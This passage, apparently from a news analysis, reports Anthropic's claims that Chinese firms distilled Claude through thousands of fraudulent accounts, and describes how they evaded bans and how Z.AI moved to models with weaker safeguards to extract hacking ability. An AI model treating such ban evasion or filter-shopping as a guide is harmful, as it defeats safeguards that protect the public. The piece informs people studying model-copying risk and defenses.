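| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These total about 190 million exchanges, even though Anthropic bars Chinese companies. At its peak, Alibaba's operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or over 800 per account. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

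These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Anthropic has pushed for tighter controls on China. But it says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence, and it describes the methods in some detail. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the other models gained. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's traffic was customer requests they passed to Claude, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work.

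Anthropic's own experiments suggest that copying Claude's answers can spread dangerous abilities even when those answers contain little about hacking or biology, because better general reasoning helps with both. The copied model does not inherit Claude's safeguards. The case for relying on topic filters is weaker as a result, since a filter can withhold answers about viruses but a copier may still get much of the benefit from millions of answers about programming.

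Measures against copying models also affect honest customers. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. This makes its answers less useful for training other models, but it also makes it harder for programmers to see where Claude went wrong. Anthropic has also limited what new API accounts can change in the earlier parts of a conversation, and some developers had legitimate reasons to make such changes.

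The best evidence that a filter at the interface can slow copying, and so hold back an open-weight model, comes from Z.AI. According to Anthropic, Z.AI tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the filter made the answers much less useful. Z.AI's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. They used the other company's model to solve hacking problems and Opus mainly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 still became the best open-weight model for hacking. Fable's filter may have delayed it or made it somewhat worse, but the effect would have been larger if the other company's filter had been as strict.
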